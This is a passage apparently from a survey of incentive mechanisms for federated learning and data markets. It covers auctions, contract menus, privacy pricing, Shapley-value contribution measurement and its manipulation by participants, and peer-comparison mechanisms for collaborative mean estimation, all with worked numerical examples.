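*CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to several buyers, who can pool their budgets or spend them separately. Each buyer can also limit how many owners it hires from one group, such as owners whose data come from the same source. An owner's value is its reputation, based on its performance in earlier tasks. The guaranteed share of the best possible total value shrinks as reputations become more unequal. If the best owner's reputation is ten times the worst's, the pooled version guarantees only a twelfth.

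Liu and colleagues tested their auctions with 120 simulated owners, some of whom had mislabelled images. When twelve buyers pooled their budgets to classify pictures of clothing, their models were 79% accurate on average, compared with 56% under an older auction the researchers had adapted for several buyers. With only two buyers, the models were 80% accurate under both auctions. The newer auction therefore seems to help mainly by coordinating many buyers, so the test gives little reason to think it would help a single server.

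Truthfulness may also matter less in large markets. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes work by Bhawalkar and colleagues on auctions with a budget that pay winners their bids. In a large market, these auctions achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value at equilibrium. *Compensation Design* itself argues for simpler payment rules, because a platform can't constantly ask millions of AI agents for their costs.

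### A menu of contracts

An auction needs competing sellers. A server buying from a single owner can instead offer a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of data and a payment, and let the owner choose.

Suppose $q$ units of data are worth $8\sqrt{q}$ to the server, and the owner's cost per unit is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the server knew the cost, it would buy until the value of another unit fell to that cost. It would buy 16 units from a low-cost owner for 16, or 4 units from a high-cost owner for 8. Its gain would be 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, or 12 on average.

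If the server offers these two contracts without knowing the owner's cost, a low-cost owner will take the one meant for high-cost owners. It would receive 8 for data that cost it 4 to supply, whereas the larger contract would give it no profit. To make the larger contract equally attractive, the server would have to pay 20 for the 16 units. The server's average gain would then be 10.

The server can do better by making the small contract less tempting. A low-cost owner who takes the small contract saves 1 per unit compared with a high-cost owner, so each unit removed from that contract also takes 1 off the extra payment in the large one. The best menu is:

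| Contract | Units | Payment | Low-cost owner gains | High-cost owner gains | Server gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16 | 17.78 | 1.78 | −14.22 | 14.22 |
| Small | 1.78 | 3.56 | 1.78 | 0 | 7.11 |

The low-cost owner is indifferent between the contracts, so a tiny bonus makes it choose the large one. The high-cost owner takes the small one. The server treats each unit from a high-cost owner as if it cost 3, which is the true cost of 2 plus the 1 it adds to a low-cost owner's payment. It therefore stops buying from the high-cost owner at 1.78 units, where another unit would be worth 3.

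The server's average gain is 10.67, down from 12 when it knew the cost. Of the 1.33 it loses, 0.89 goes to low-cost owners and 0.44 is wasted because the server buys too little from high-cost owners. High-cost owners gain nothing whether or not the server knows their cost. If four owners in five had low costs, the server would ask a high-cost owner for only 0.44 units, because shrinking that contract lets it pay low-cost owners less, and it would meet them more often.

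How well the menu works depends on how accurately the server estimates owners' costs. If the higher cost were really 2.1, high-cost owners would refuse the small contract, and the server would lose its 7.11 gain from each of them. An auction doesn't require the server to guess the costs in advance.

*From Welfare to Utility* (2026) distinguishes a hard budget, which the buyer can never exceed, from a soft budget, which the buyer has to meet only on average. Under this menu, the buyer pays 10.67 on average, but a buyer with a hard budget would need 17.78 available in case the owner's cost turned out to be low.

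*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to phones. The owner's type is the quality of its data, and each contract sets a processor speed and a reward. Better data require fewer training steps, so they use less energy. As in the example, the server pays the worst type just enough to take part, and pays each better type just enough to keep it from taking the contract meant for the next type down. The server caps only the expected total of the rewards, so the budget is soft.

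The researchers simulated 100 owners of ten equally common types. In the reported results, each type did best with the contract meant for it, and the server earned more than in a game that gave owners more freedom to choose their contribution. The first result follows from how the researchers constructed the contracts, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real phone owners would choose well.

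Menus get harder to design when owners differ in several ways, because the buyer may have no single way to rank them from cheapest to most expensive. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) describes a scheme for drones with four kinds of cost. The scheme combines the costs of sensing and computing into one number, bases the menu on that number, and then adds fixed compensation for travel and data transmission.

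### Paying owners to add less noise

Owners who take part can also lose some privacy, because an update may reveal something about the data behind it. Ghosh and Roth (2010) began the study of markets in which people sell this privacy in *Selling Privacy at Auction*. They measure it with *differential privacy*, which uses random noise to guarantee that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, for example, using a person's data can raise a 2% chance of being refused insurance to at most about 2.2%.

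For small $\varepsilon$, the most a person can expect to lose is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so a single number $c$, the cost per unit of $\varepsilon$, can describe an owner's private cost. The earlier payment rule for costs then applies, with $\varepsilon$ as the amount sold. When owners add the noise to their own updates, doubling $\varepsilon$ halves the typical size of the noise and doubles the owner's privacy cost. An owner with $c = 0.2$ would want at least 0.2 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.4 for $\varepsilon = 2$.

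*JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) lets the server decide how often to use each owner as well as how much privacy to buy. Many earlier mechanisms used all owners equally often, so the server had to pay even the most privacy-sensitive owners or accept very noisy updates from them. Owners report their sensitivity $c$, and the server then sets each owner's probability of selection, its $\varepsilon$ and a single payment for the whole training run. An owner does best on average by reporting truthfully, given what it expects of the others.

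The server minimises total payments plus a weighted estimate of training loss. The estimated loss rises with the noise, and also when the server uses some owners more than others, since the model then reflects their data too heavily. Xu and colleagues prove that the best plan is to rank owners by virtual cost, drop the most expensive ones, use most of the others at the normal rate, and give the remaining share to the cheapest. With ten owners, the server might drop three, use one 5% of the time and five 10% of the time each, and use the cheapest for the remaining 45%.

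Given these probabilities, an owner's $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $p^{2/3}/v^{1/3}$, where $p$ is its probability of selection and $v$ is its virtual cost. Suppose the cheapest owner is a quarter as sensitive to privacy loss as an owner that the server selects 10% of the time. The cheapest owner gives up about 4.3 times as much privacy, so its total privacy cost is about 8% higher.

### How much JSAM gains

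Xu and colleagues tested JSAM with 100 simulated owners on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the server spent little, JSAM was more accurate than the other methods, by up to 8% according to the results section or 15% according to the abstract. The advantage disappeared when the server spent a lot. On CIFAR-10 with similar data at every owner, JSAM and equal selection both cost about 591 and reached accuracies of 77.4% and 77.5%, respectively.

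Simply leaving out the most sensitive owners may achieve much of the gain. Using only the 50 or 75 least sensitive owners was up to 12% more accurate than equal selection when spending was low or moderate. Adjusting how often the server uses the remaining owners may therefore add less.

In the tests, a server that knew everyone's sensitivity paid 418 for 77.7% accuracy, so not knowing it raised the payment by about 41%.

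JSAM's reliance on the cheapest owner could be a problem in practice. In one test, it used 41 of the 100 owners, and the formula implies that the cheapest of them filled about 60% of the places. That would be worrying for a medical model.

### What invented costs can't show

Xu and colleagues simulated the owners' costs in these experiments by drawing privacy sensitivities at random between 0 and 1, and the 591 isn't in any currency. JSAM should help when the budget is small and makes little difference when it is large, but a group of hospitals can't tell from these results which case applies to its own budget. The gain also depends on how much sensitivities vary. If all owners had nearly the same sensitivity, the server would save little by leaving some out.

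Liu and colleagues assigned higher costs to owners with better data. Owners with 40–60% of their images labelled correctly had costs of 2 to 4, and those with 80–100% had costs of 4 to 6. At the midpoints, the best data cost about 1.7 times as much as the worst and had 1.8 times as many correct labels. If reputation rose in line with accuracy, the best data would be only slightly better value. If the best data instead cost three times as much as the worst, the same auction would tend to buy the worst.

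Kang and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, better data save energy, so the owners with the best data are the cheapest to hire. This may be true of a phone's battery use, but careful labelling usually costs money.

Simulations on standard image sets can show that a mechanism is quick to compute, stays within its budget and picks owners whose data train a good model, given the assumed costs. They can't show what real owners would charge, or whether those owners would understand the rules well enough to bid truthfully. Even a small auction that paid real data owners would be much more informative.

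### When the people with the most useful data charge the most

Ghosh and Roth point out that buying from the cheapest sellers can produce a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an embarrassing condition and want $50 each for their data, while the others want $5. A researcher who buys from the cheapest 500 patients, or even the cheapest 900, will find no cases and conclude that nobody has the condition.

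JSAM has the same weakness because it excludes the most privacy-sensitive owners. Its penalty for unequal selection treats every owner's absence as equally harmful, but losing the only hospital that treats a rare disease would do far more damage than losing one of many similar hospitals.

The price someone asks for their data can itself reveal private information. In Ghosh and Roth's example, Alice demands much more for her data after visiting a cancer specialist. They prove that, in general, no mechanism can compensate people for what their reported costs reveal, leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed out, and still produce a useful estimate. Fleischer and Lyu avoid this result by assuming that the buyer already knows how costs are distributed among people with each kind of data. This is a strong assumption when the buyer is still trying to learn about the condition being studied.

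### When the same owners return

A server that learns an owner's cost in the first round of training has an incentive to use it to set a lower payment in the second. In the two-contract example, a low-cost owner who takes the large contract reveals its cost. The server can then offer 16 for 16 units in the next round, which leaves the owner with no gain. If the owner takes the small contract instead, it still gains 1.78 in the first round. The server then treats it as a high-cost owner and offers 8 for 4 units, so the owner gains another 4. Low-cost owners who expect this will pretend to have high costs.

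The server can avoid the problem by promising to offer the same menu every round, but that promise is hard to keep. Once an owner has taken the small contract, the server could gain another 0.89 by buying 4 units instead of 1.78, and the owner would have no reason to object. *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025) caps the server's spending in each round, but the cap alone doesn't stop owners from hiding their costs.

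Repeated auctions make collusion easier. If C asks for 60 instead of 50 in the four-owner auction, its score falls to 30 and the payments to A and B rise by 10 each. C loses nothing, since it wasn't going to win, and A and B can do the same for C in a later round. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) uses deposits and VCG-based payments to make truthful bidding best for each owner, but, as with exploit auctions, this doesn't prevent collusion.

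### When the server can't verify quality

The auctions above assume that the server knows how good each owner's data are. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the server has to rely on owners to report the quality themselves. In the paper, a buyer wants to estimate a number, such as an average, and buys data from a single seller. The buyer scores each seller by multiplying its price per record by the variance of its data, which gives the price of a fixed amount of information. The seller with the lowest score wins and receives the runner-up's price for that information.

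Suppose the winner's records cost 1 each and have a variance of 9, which gives a score of 9, and the runner-up's score is 16. If the buyer cares enough about accuracy to want 90 records, the formula pays the winner 160 in total, leaving a profit of 70. Now suppose the winner claims a variance of 4.5. The buyer thinks it needs only 45 records, but it still pays 160 because it believes it is getting the same amount of information. The seller's profit rises to 115, and the expected squared error of the buyer's estimate doubles.

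If the variance is public, the seller has no such opportunity, and truthful bidding is best. Otherwise the buyer has to test the data after delivery, as Hu and colleagues propose, or trust the seller's records. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for a market in training data, assumes that nobody can forge the records of where data came from.

The server also can't easily verify how much noise an owner adds. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) requires a privacy auction to give owners no reason to lie about how much they value privacy or what $\varepsilon$ they will accept. But an owner can report both truthfully and still add more noise than it agreed to. If the server pays for $\varepsilon = 2$ and the owner adds enough noise for $\varepsilon = 1$, the owner halves its privacy cost and keeps the full payment.

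## Paying participants by their measured contribution

A server that can't rely on what owners say about their data can measure how much each owner improves the model and pay them accordingly. Measuring this is hard because an owner's effect on the model depends on whose data it has already been trained on.

### The Shapley value of three hospitals' data

Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, give an example with three hospitals. The model's accuracy depends on whose data it has learned from:

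| Data from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hospital | 0.10 |
| Hospital 1 only | 0.50 |
| Hospital 2 only | 0.70 |
| Hospital 3 only | 0.60 |
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| Hospitals 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| Hospitals 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| All three hospitals | 0.96 |

The *Shapley value* is a participant's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join. If hospital 1 joins first, it adds 0.40. If it joins second, it adds 0.10 after hospital 2 or 0.30 after hospital 3, an average of 0.20. If it joins last, it adds 0.06. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.06, which is 0.22. Hospitals 2 and 3 each have a value of 0.32. The three values sum to 0.86, the total improvement from 0.10 to 0.96.

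For $n$ participants, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before participant $i$ in a random order.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the classic argument for this formula, which is that it is the only one with these four properties. The values add up to the total improvement. Participants with the same effect get the same value. A participant that adds the same amount to every group gets that amount, so one that adds nothing gets nothing. Finally, values measured on separate test sets can be added together.

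Because of this last property, the choice of test set can greatly change a participant's measured value. Suppose a hospital's value is 0.20 on common cases and 0.60 on rare ones. Its overall value is 0.22 if rare cases make up 5% of the test set, and 0.40 if they make up half. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists agreement on a test set and the amount of computation as the two main obstacles to using Shapley values in federated learning.

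### Estimating the values

Three hospitals require eight models, counting the untrained one. Each additional participant doubles the number, so ten participants require 1,024 and twenty require over a million. (*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* gives 3.6 million for ten participants, but that is the number of possible orders, and many orders involve the same groups.)

One way to save time is to train models for only a sample of the groups. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), sampling can reduce the number of evaluations from about $2^n$ to a multiple of $n \log^2 n$. Another is to reuse the updates that participants send during normal training. The server can add any combination of these updates to the current model and test the result without further training. Wei and colleagues prefer sampling because methods that reuse updates usually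 have no guarantee of accuracy.

In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They sort participants with similar updates into clusters, about ten for 100 participants, and estimate each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random orders. They then divide that value among the cluster's members according to how well each update matches the direction that improves the model on a trusted test set. In a test with 16 participants, this method took half a second, while computing exact values took about five hours. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.985, where 1 means identical. With 100 simulated hospitals and a set of chest X-rays, the method took 14 seconds, compared with over five hours for ordinary sampling.

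The reported correlations for larger groups are 0.94 to 0.97 but are weaker evidence, because exact values were available only for the 16 participants. A method can also rank participants well and still pay them badly. Cheng and colleagues deliberately exaggerate differences within a cluster to reward hospitals with rare cases, whose unusual updates other methods can mistake for attacks. With their settings, a modest difference in alignment makes one hospital's payment 148 times another's.

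Participants may also be able to inflate these scores. The alignment score grows with the size of the update, so a participant could increase its pay by sending a larger one. Cheng and colleagues' guarantees apply to the updates participants report, but don't establish that participants have a reason to report honestly. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) uses a simpler score, which multiplies an update's similarity to the average update by the update's size. This score needs no test set, but a participant with a positive score can at least double it by doubling its update, unless the server limits the size.

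### Two payment rules

Alkarmi and colleagues compare two ways to set payments when participants choose how much data to supply. In their model, participant $i$ receives a model with accuracy

$$a_i = 1 - \xi_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the amount of data that participant $j$ supplies, $w_{ij}$ is how useful each unit of that data is to participant $i$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly accuracy improves. Participant $i$ incurs a cost of $\gamma_i$ for each unit they supply. With $\beta = 1$ and all data equally useful, accuracy is $1 - 1/(s+1)$, as in the earlier examples.

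The Shapley rule comes from Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*. Let $\phi_i$ be participant $i$'s Shapley share of the total accuracy that all participants enjoy. The payment to $i$ is

$$p_i = \phi_i - a_i$$

so its accuracy and payment together equal its Shapley share. A participant that gets more from the model than its share pays the difference to others.

The externality rule adapts the mechanism from the three-firm security example. At equilibrium, the payment to $i$ is

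$$p_i = \gamma_i s_i - \beta\,\xi_i^{-\beta-1}(\xi_i - 1)$$

The first term reimburses $i$ for its data. The second is a tax on the useful data $i$ receives, with a price per unit equal to the value to $i$ of one more unit. Both rules are budget-balanced. As in the security example, every Nash equilibrium under the externality rule is socially optimal, provided that at least three participants benefit from each participant's data.

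In the earlier example of three identical participants with a cost of 0.03 per unit, the optimum is 3 units each, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 and a net benefit of 0.81. One more unit would be worth 0.01 to each participant, so each pays 0.01 for each of the 9 units, or 0.09 in total. Each also gets back the 0.09 it spent on its own 3 units, so the payments cancel out.

### Why the Shapley rule collects too much data

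At that optimum, another unit of data is worth 0.03 to the three participants together, which equals its cost. But under the Shapley rule, its supplier also gets credit for what the unit would have added to smaller groups, where data are scarcer. The unit would be worth 0.188 to all three if the supplier joined first and 0.061 if it joined second. Averaging these with the 0.03 for joining last gives 0.093, so the supplier gains about three times what the unit costs.

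All three therefore keep adding data until each supplies about 5.9 units. Accuracy rises to 0.95, but each participant nets only 0.77. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, in their model, the Shapley rule never reaches the social optimum if everyone supplies some data but nobody supplies all they have. As with accuracy shaping, the extra data may still be worthwhile if people outside the federation benefit from the model.

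Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the outcomes for three identical participants at seven data costs and three values of $\beta$. The Shapley rule always led to more data collection and a lower total net benefit. The difference was largest when accuracy improved quickly with more data.

They then trained real models on handwritten digits, with 400 images per participant. When data cost little, the two rules gave similar results. When data cost ten times as much, the Shapley rule produced slightly higher accuracy but a lower total net benefit, and some participants would have done better alone. This shouldn't happen with identical participants at equilibrium, but contributions may have kept fluctuating and never quite reached it.

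The test also gives the externality rule an advantage it would not have in practice, because the researchers found the rule's equilibrium by searching over possible contributions, whereas real participants would have to find it by exchanging proposals.

### When training alone pays better

In the example with three identical participants, each would net 0.68 by training alone, so both rules are individually rational. This changes when some participants' data are more useful than others'.

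Suppose collecting data costs a clinic with unusual patients 0.04 per unit. Alone, it would collect 4 units and net 0.64. Two hospitals offer to share 5 units each. Their data are fully useful to the clinic, but the clinic's data are almost useless to them. The clinic's Shapley share therefore depends almost entirely on what its data add to its own model. Its data can add at most 1 if it joins first, 1/6 if it joins second and 1/11 if it joins last, because the hospitals' data already provide the rest of the model's value. However much data the clinic supplies, its share can't exceed the average of these three limits, about 0.42, so it does better alone.

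Alkarmi and colleagues suggest covering such shortfalls with an upfront payment, which here would have to be at least 0.22. The money would have to come from outside, because the Shapley rule leaves none over.

The clinic does much better under the externality rule. It would stop collecting its own data, pay about 0.08 for the hospitals' 10 units and net 0.83.

More generally, when $\beta = 1$, a participant's net payoff is the square of its accuracy, both under the externality rule and when it trains alone on the amount of data that is best for it to collect. The externality rule is therefore individually rational if the federation provides at least as much useful data as the participant would have collected alone. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the federation does this as long as nobody's data harm anyone else, because each participant's data are then worth at least as much to the group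 as to that participant.

### Reciprocity

Participants may also care whether they get back as much as they put in. Murhekar and colleagues measure this by adding each participant's accuracy and payment, then dividing the sum by the participant's Shapley share. A rule's *reciprocity* is the lowest ratio for any participant at any equilibrium. The Shapley rule has a reciprocity of 1 because it sets the sum equal to the Shapley share.

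Under the externality rule, the ratios are 1 when identical participants supply equal amounts, but they can be very uneven otherwise. Alkarmi and colleagues report these ratios for three participants:

| Usefulness of data | Participant 0 | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uneven | 0.995 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Uneven, and participant 0's data harm participant 1 | 0.915 | 3.38 | 0.68 |

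In the second case, a unit of participant 2's data is three times as useful to participant 1 as a unit of its own. But participant 1 pays only what one more unit would be worth to it, which is little once it has plenty of data, so participant 2 gets only 80% of its Shapley share. Participant 2 is still better off than it would be alone, so it has reason to object to how the gains are divided, but no reason to leave.

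### When one participant's data harm another's model

Hospitals that label images differently or follow different clinical protocols can make each other's models worse. In the formula, $w_{ij}$ is then negative. Alkarmi and colleagues measure participant $i$'s net effect on the others by

$$T_i = \sum_{k \ne i} w_{ki}\,\xi_k^{-\beta-1}$$

which weights its effect on each of the others by how much that participant would gain from more data. They prove that if everyone still supplies some data at the optimum, the externality rule leaves a participant worse off than training alone exactly when $T_i$ is negative. The tax makes it pay for the harm it does.

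In a test with four participants, three found one another's data fully useful, while the fourth's data ranged from harmful to mildly helpful. Under the externality rule, the fourth participant was always better off leaving if its data did any harm. The Shapley rule also accounted for how the others' data affected the fourth. If their data harmed it slightly, the fourth received enough compensation to stay, even when its own data did mild harm. If the fourth benefited from their data, joining was worthwhile only if it helped them by more than a minimum amount.

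Alkarmi and colleagues consider the externality rule's result slightly better, because it doesn't encourage harmful participants to stay. But a participant with harmful data might still benefit from the model, so it may be better to sell that participant access and leave its data out.

### Why leaving costs more than in shared security

In the three-firm security example, the externality mechanism gave each firm a payoff of 3, but a firm could get 4 by leaving because the other two still protected it. Federated learning avoids this problem only if the server can withhold the model from participants who leave.

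Suppose one of the three identical participants leaves. The other two would together collect about 7.2 units, for an accuracy of 0.88. If the participant that left could still use their model, it would net 0.88, more than the 0.81 it got by staying. If the server withholds the model, the participant nets only the 0.68 it can get by training alone. The externality rule is the same in both cases, so whether it keeps participants from leaving depends on whether the server can deny the model to those who leave.

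### Registering the same data twice

Under the Shapley value, two sellers with identical data each get half the money. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that if one of them registers a second copy under another account, its two accounts together get two-thirds and the honest seller gets one-third, even though the extra copy doesn't improve the model.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying data never lowers an owner's total Shapley value if data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new. Each copy makes it more likely that one of the owner's accounts will join early, when its data are worth most. If hospital 1 in the first example registers twice, its total value rises from 0.22 to 0.277. With more copies, it approaches 0.40, the value of its data alone.

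Other formulas remove this incentive by giving less weight to small groups. The table applies them to the same three hospitals:

| Formula | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Total paid | Hospital 1 if registered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.220 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.860 | 0.277 |
| Banzhaf | 0.215 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.845 | 0.215 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.237 | 0.610 | 0.143 |
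| Leave-one-out | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value averages a participant's contribution over all groups of the others, weighting each group equally. An owner who submits one extra copy of their data receives the same total payment, and further copies lower it. Han and colleagues' Robust Shapley value reduces the weight on small groups, so even one copy lowers the owner's payment. Leave-one-out measures only what the full group would lose without the participant. By that measure, a copied dataset is worth nothing, but so are the data of two honest hospitals that happen to have the same records.

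These formulas don't always pay out the model's full value, and scaling up the payments so that they do can restore the incentive to copy. If the Banzhaf payments were always scaled to total 0.86, hospital 1 would get 0.219 with one account and 0.243 with two.

Copying can also hurt other participants even when it doesn't help the copier. Under the unscaled Banzhaf value, hospital 2's pay falls from 0.315 to 0.248 when hospital 1 registers twice.

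An owner might disguise a copy by adding a little noise. Han and colleagues show that the owner gains little if the disguised copies add almost nothing to one another. According to *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), the designers of the 2018 marketplace proposed reducing the Shapley values of sellers with similar data. But this also penalises honest sellers whose data happen to be similar.

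A consortium of known hospitals can check its members' identities, but this is much harder with millions of phones. Identity checks also don't stop a real hospital from contributing a public dataset that another member has already supplied.

### A server that understates contributions

The server may gain by cheating too. Suppose the company running the server promises $1 million per unit of Shapley value, so it owes $220,000 to hospital 1, whose value is 0.22. If the company reports 0.12 instead, it saves $100,000. Hospital 1 can't check the figure without the other hospitals' updates and the test set. *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021) notes that earlier valuation methods assumed the server would evaluate contributions honestly. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022), a review, describes who should validate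 contributions as an open question.

A fixed total payment would remove part of the company's incentive to understate contributions. If the company has to divide $860,000 among the hospitals regardless of the measurements, understating one hospital's contribution only moves money to the others. The company could still favour a hospital it owns, or invent a participant. Formulas that don't pay out the full amount are riskier, because whoever runs the server keeps the rest.

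The server could also commit to its inputs by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before training and of each update when it arrives. These fingerprints would reveal any later change. Procaccia and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs and auditable records as practical ways to verify contributions. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the server applied the agreed formula to the committed updates and test set without revealing either. It couldn't show that the test set was representative or that a hospital's records were genuine.

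Secure computation can also hide the inputs from the server. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) calculates Shapley values while the models and test data remain encrypted. Its first method does all the calculations on encrypted numbers, which is slow. A faster version avoids the slowest step, multiplying encrypted models by encrypted test data, and skips some test cases that barely affect the result. The encryption protects the hospitals' secrets, but it doesn't by itself prove that the server did the right calculation.

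### Valuing updates that the server can't see

To protect participants' privacy, many federations use *secure aggregation*, which gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. The server then can't calculate Shapley values in the usual way, which requires testing the model with only some of the updates.

One alternative is to add noise to each update. *Beyond Statistical Estimation* (2024) describes a system that estimates Shapley values from noisy updates and sends payments to wallet addresses. But noise that hides a participant's data also makes that participant's contribution harder to measure.

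*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) keeps secure aggregation and lets participants do some of the measuring. The server has the model from before and after the round. Each participant can also test the old model with only its own update added, and the new model with its own update removed. Together, these models cover 22 of the 1,024 possible groups when there are ten participants.

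A participant's Fair-Private score is the average of what it adds to the old model and what the new model loses without it, with all scores scaled to a fixed total. For the three hospitals, this gives 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32, almost exactly the Shapley values. In tests with nine participants on four image datasets, rankings by this score correlated with the true Shapley rankings at 0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out.

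These results assume honest reports, but each participant calculates its own score. If hospital 1 reported twice its true score, its payment would rise from 0.22 to 0.35. The participants also need the test set to calculate their scores, so a dishonest one could train on it.

Everybody-Else, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' other score, rates each participant by averaging reports from only the other participants, again scaled to a fixed total. Each participant reports how much better the full model is than a model with only its own update, and how much the others achieve without it. Everybody-Else ranks participants about as accurately as Fair-Private does.

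The payments would be much less accurate. Any two participants' scores are based mostly on the same reports, so the scores are close together. With nine participants, an equal split would give each 11.1% of the total, and nobody can get more than 12.5%, however much they contribute, unless someone's data make the model worse. The researchers' comparison with Shapley values hides this because it first subtracts the lowest score from every score. In their own three-participant example, a participant that contributes nothing gets a quarter of the money.

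Everybody-Else is also easier to manipulate than its designers suggest. A participant can raise its own payment by underreporting, because this lowers the others' scores and the scores are scaled to a fixed total. If hospital 1 reported zero, its payment would rise from 0.27 to 0.43. The designers note the effect on the others' scores but treat the participant's own score as safe. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious reports or using the median instead of the average, which may help in larger groups. With three hospitals, the median makes no difference, because each hospital has only two reports on it and the median of two numbers is their average.

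## Getting honest updates when data quality cannot be observed

Measuring contributions requires a test set that everyone trusts. Without one, a server could pay for the amount of data or the quality that participants report, but participants can profit by cheating in either case. If the server pays 1 per record and a real record costs 0.80 to collect, an honest participant earns 0.20 per record, while one that invents its records earns 1. Paying for reported quality rewards exaggeration, as when the seller in Hu and colleagues' model claims half its true variance. In federated learning, a participant can also skip the training and send random numbers as its update.

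The server can instead compare participants' reports with one another. An invented report tends to stand out if most of the others are real.

### Twenty-five clinics and one average

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which a group wants to estimate a single average. Each party's loss is the squared error of its final estimate plus what it spent on data.

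Suppose 25 clinics want to know the average level of a substance in patients' blood. Measurements follow a bell curve with a variance of 100, and each costs 0.01. A clinic working alone with $n$ measurements has an expected loss of $100/n + 0.01n$, which reaches its minimum of 2 at 100 measurements. If the clinics share all their measurements, it is best for each to take 20. Each then has an error of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2, for a loss of 0.4.

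This plan isn't an equilibrium, because clinics can free-ride as the high-cost hospital did under open sharing. A clinic that takes no measurements loses only 0.21. If the server simply pools the data, the clinics together take no more measurements than one would alone, and they lose an average of 1.04 each.

The server could withhold the pooled data from any clinic that submits fewer than 20 measurements. This works if clinics can't invent data. If they can, a clinic can submit 20 made-up numbers, collect the other 480 measurements and ignore its own submission. The made-up numbers then make the other clinics' estimates less accurate. Crude checks for fake data don't solve the problem, because a clinic can take five real measurements, fit a bell curve to them and draw 15 more from the curve.

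### Adding noise when a report stands apart

Chen and colleagues' mechanism makes the quality of the data a clinic receives depend on how closely its report matches the others:

1. The server draws 20 measurements at random from the other clinics' submissions.
2. It calculates the difference $d$ between their average and the average of the clinic's own submission.
3. It gives the clinic those 20 measurements unchanged, and the other 460 with random noise of variance $\alpha^2 d^2$ added to each.
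4. It tells the clinic how large the noise is, so that the clinic can give the noisy measurements the right weight.

Honest clinics receive noisy data too, because sampling error makes their averages differ. An average of 20 measurements has a variance of 5, so the expected squared difference between two honest averages is 10. If one clinic has only five real measurements, the expected squared difference is at least 25. The server can't require a perfect match, so it sets $\alpha$ to make the twentieth measurement just worth the cost of collecting it, which gives an $\alpha^2$ of about 28 in this example.

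The table shows one clinic's expected loss when the other 24 are honest:

| What the clinic does | Loss if the server only counts measurements | Loss under the noise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 20 measurements | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Takes 5 and invents 15 | 0.26 | At least 1.02 |
| Invents all 20 | 0.21 | Up to 5.00 |

Honesty is now a Nash equilibrium. It is also individually rational, since a clinic working alone would lose 2. However, each clinic loses 0.74, compared with 0.40 if everyone could be trusted. Chen and colleagues prove that total losses never exceed twice the minimum. If participants have to use the server's estimate as it is, a variant of the mechanism can bring total losses as close to the minimum as the designer likes. This might be the case when the server installs a model directly on participants' devices.

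There are other equilibria. For example, all the clinics could add 7 to every measurement and subtract 7 from their final estimates. This does them no harm, but it would mislead anyone else who used the data.

### When one party's data are much cheaper

Cross-checking needs enough data from other parties, which is harder to arrange when costs differ. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three parties whose costs per measurement are 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1. Total losses are lowest if the party with the lowest cost takes all the measurements. But its loss would be about 4.2, compared with 3.6 if it worked alone, and the server would have no other data to check its report against.

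Their mechanism therefore makes some high-cost parties collect more data than would otherwise be efficient. In the worst case, total losses can exceed those of the best individually rational plan with honest participants by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parties. Clinton and colleagues prove that no mechanism can avoid losses of this order in every case. Peer comparison can make honesty an equilibrium, but they also prove that no efficient mechanism can make honesty the best choice whatever the others do (strategy-proofness), or guarantee that an honest party does better than it would alone when the others misbehave.

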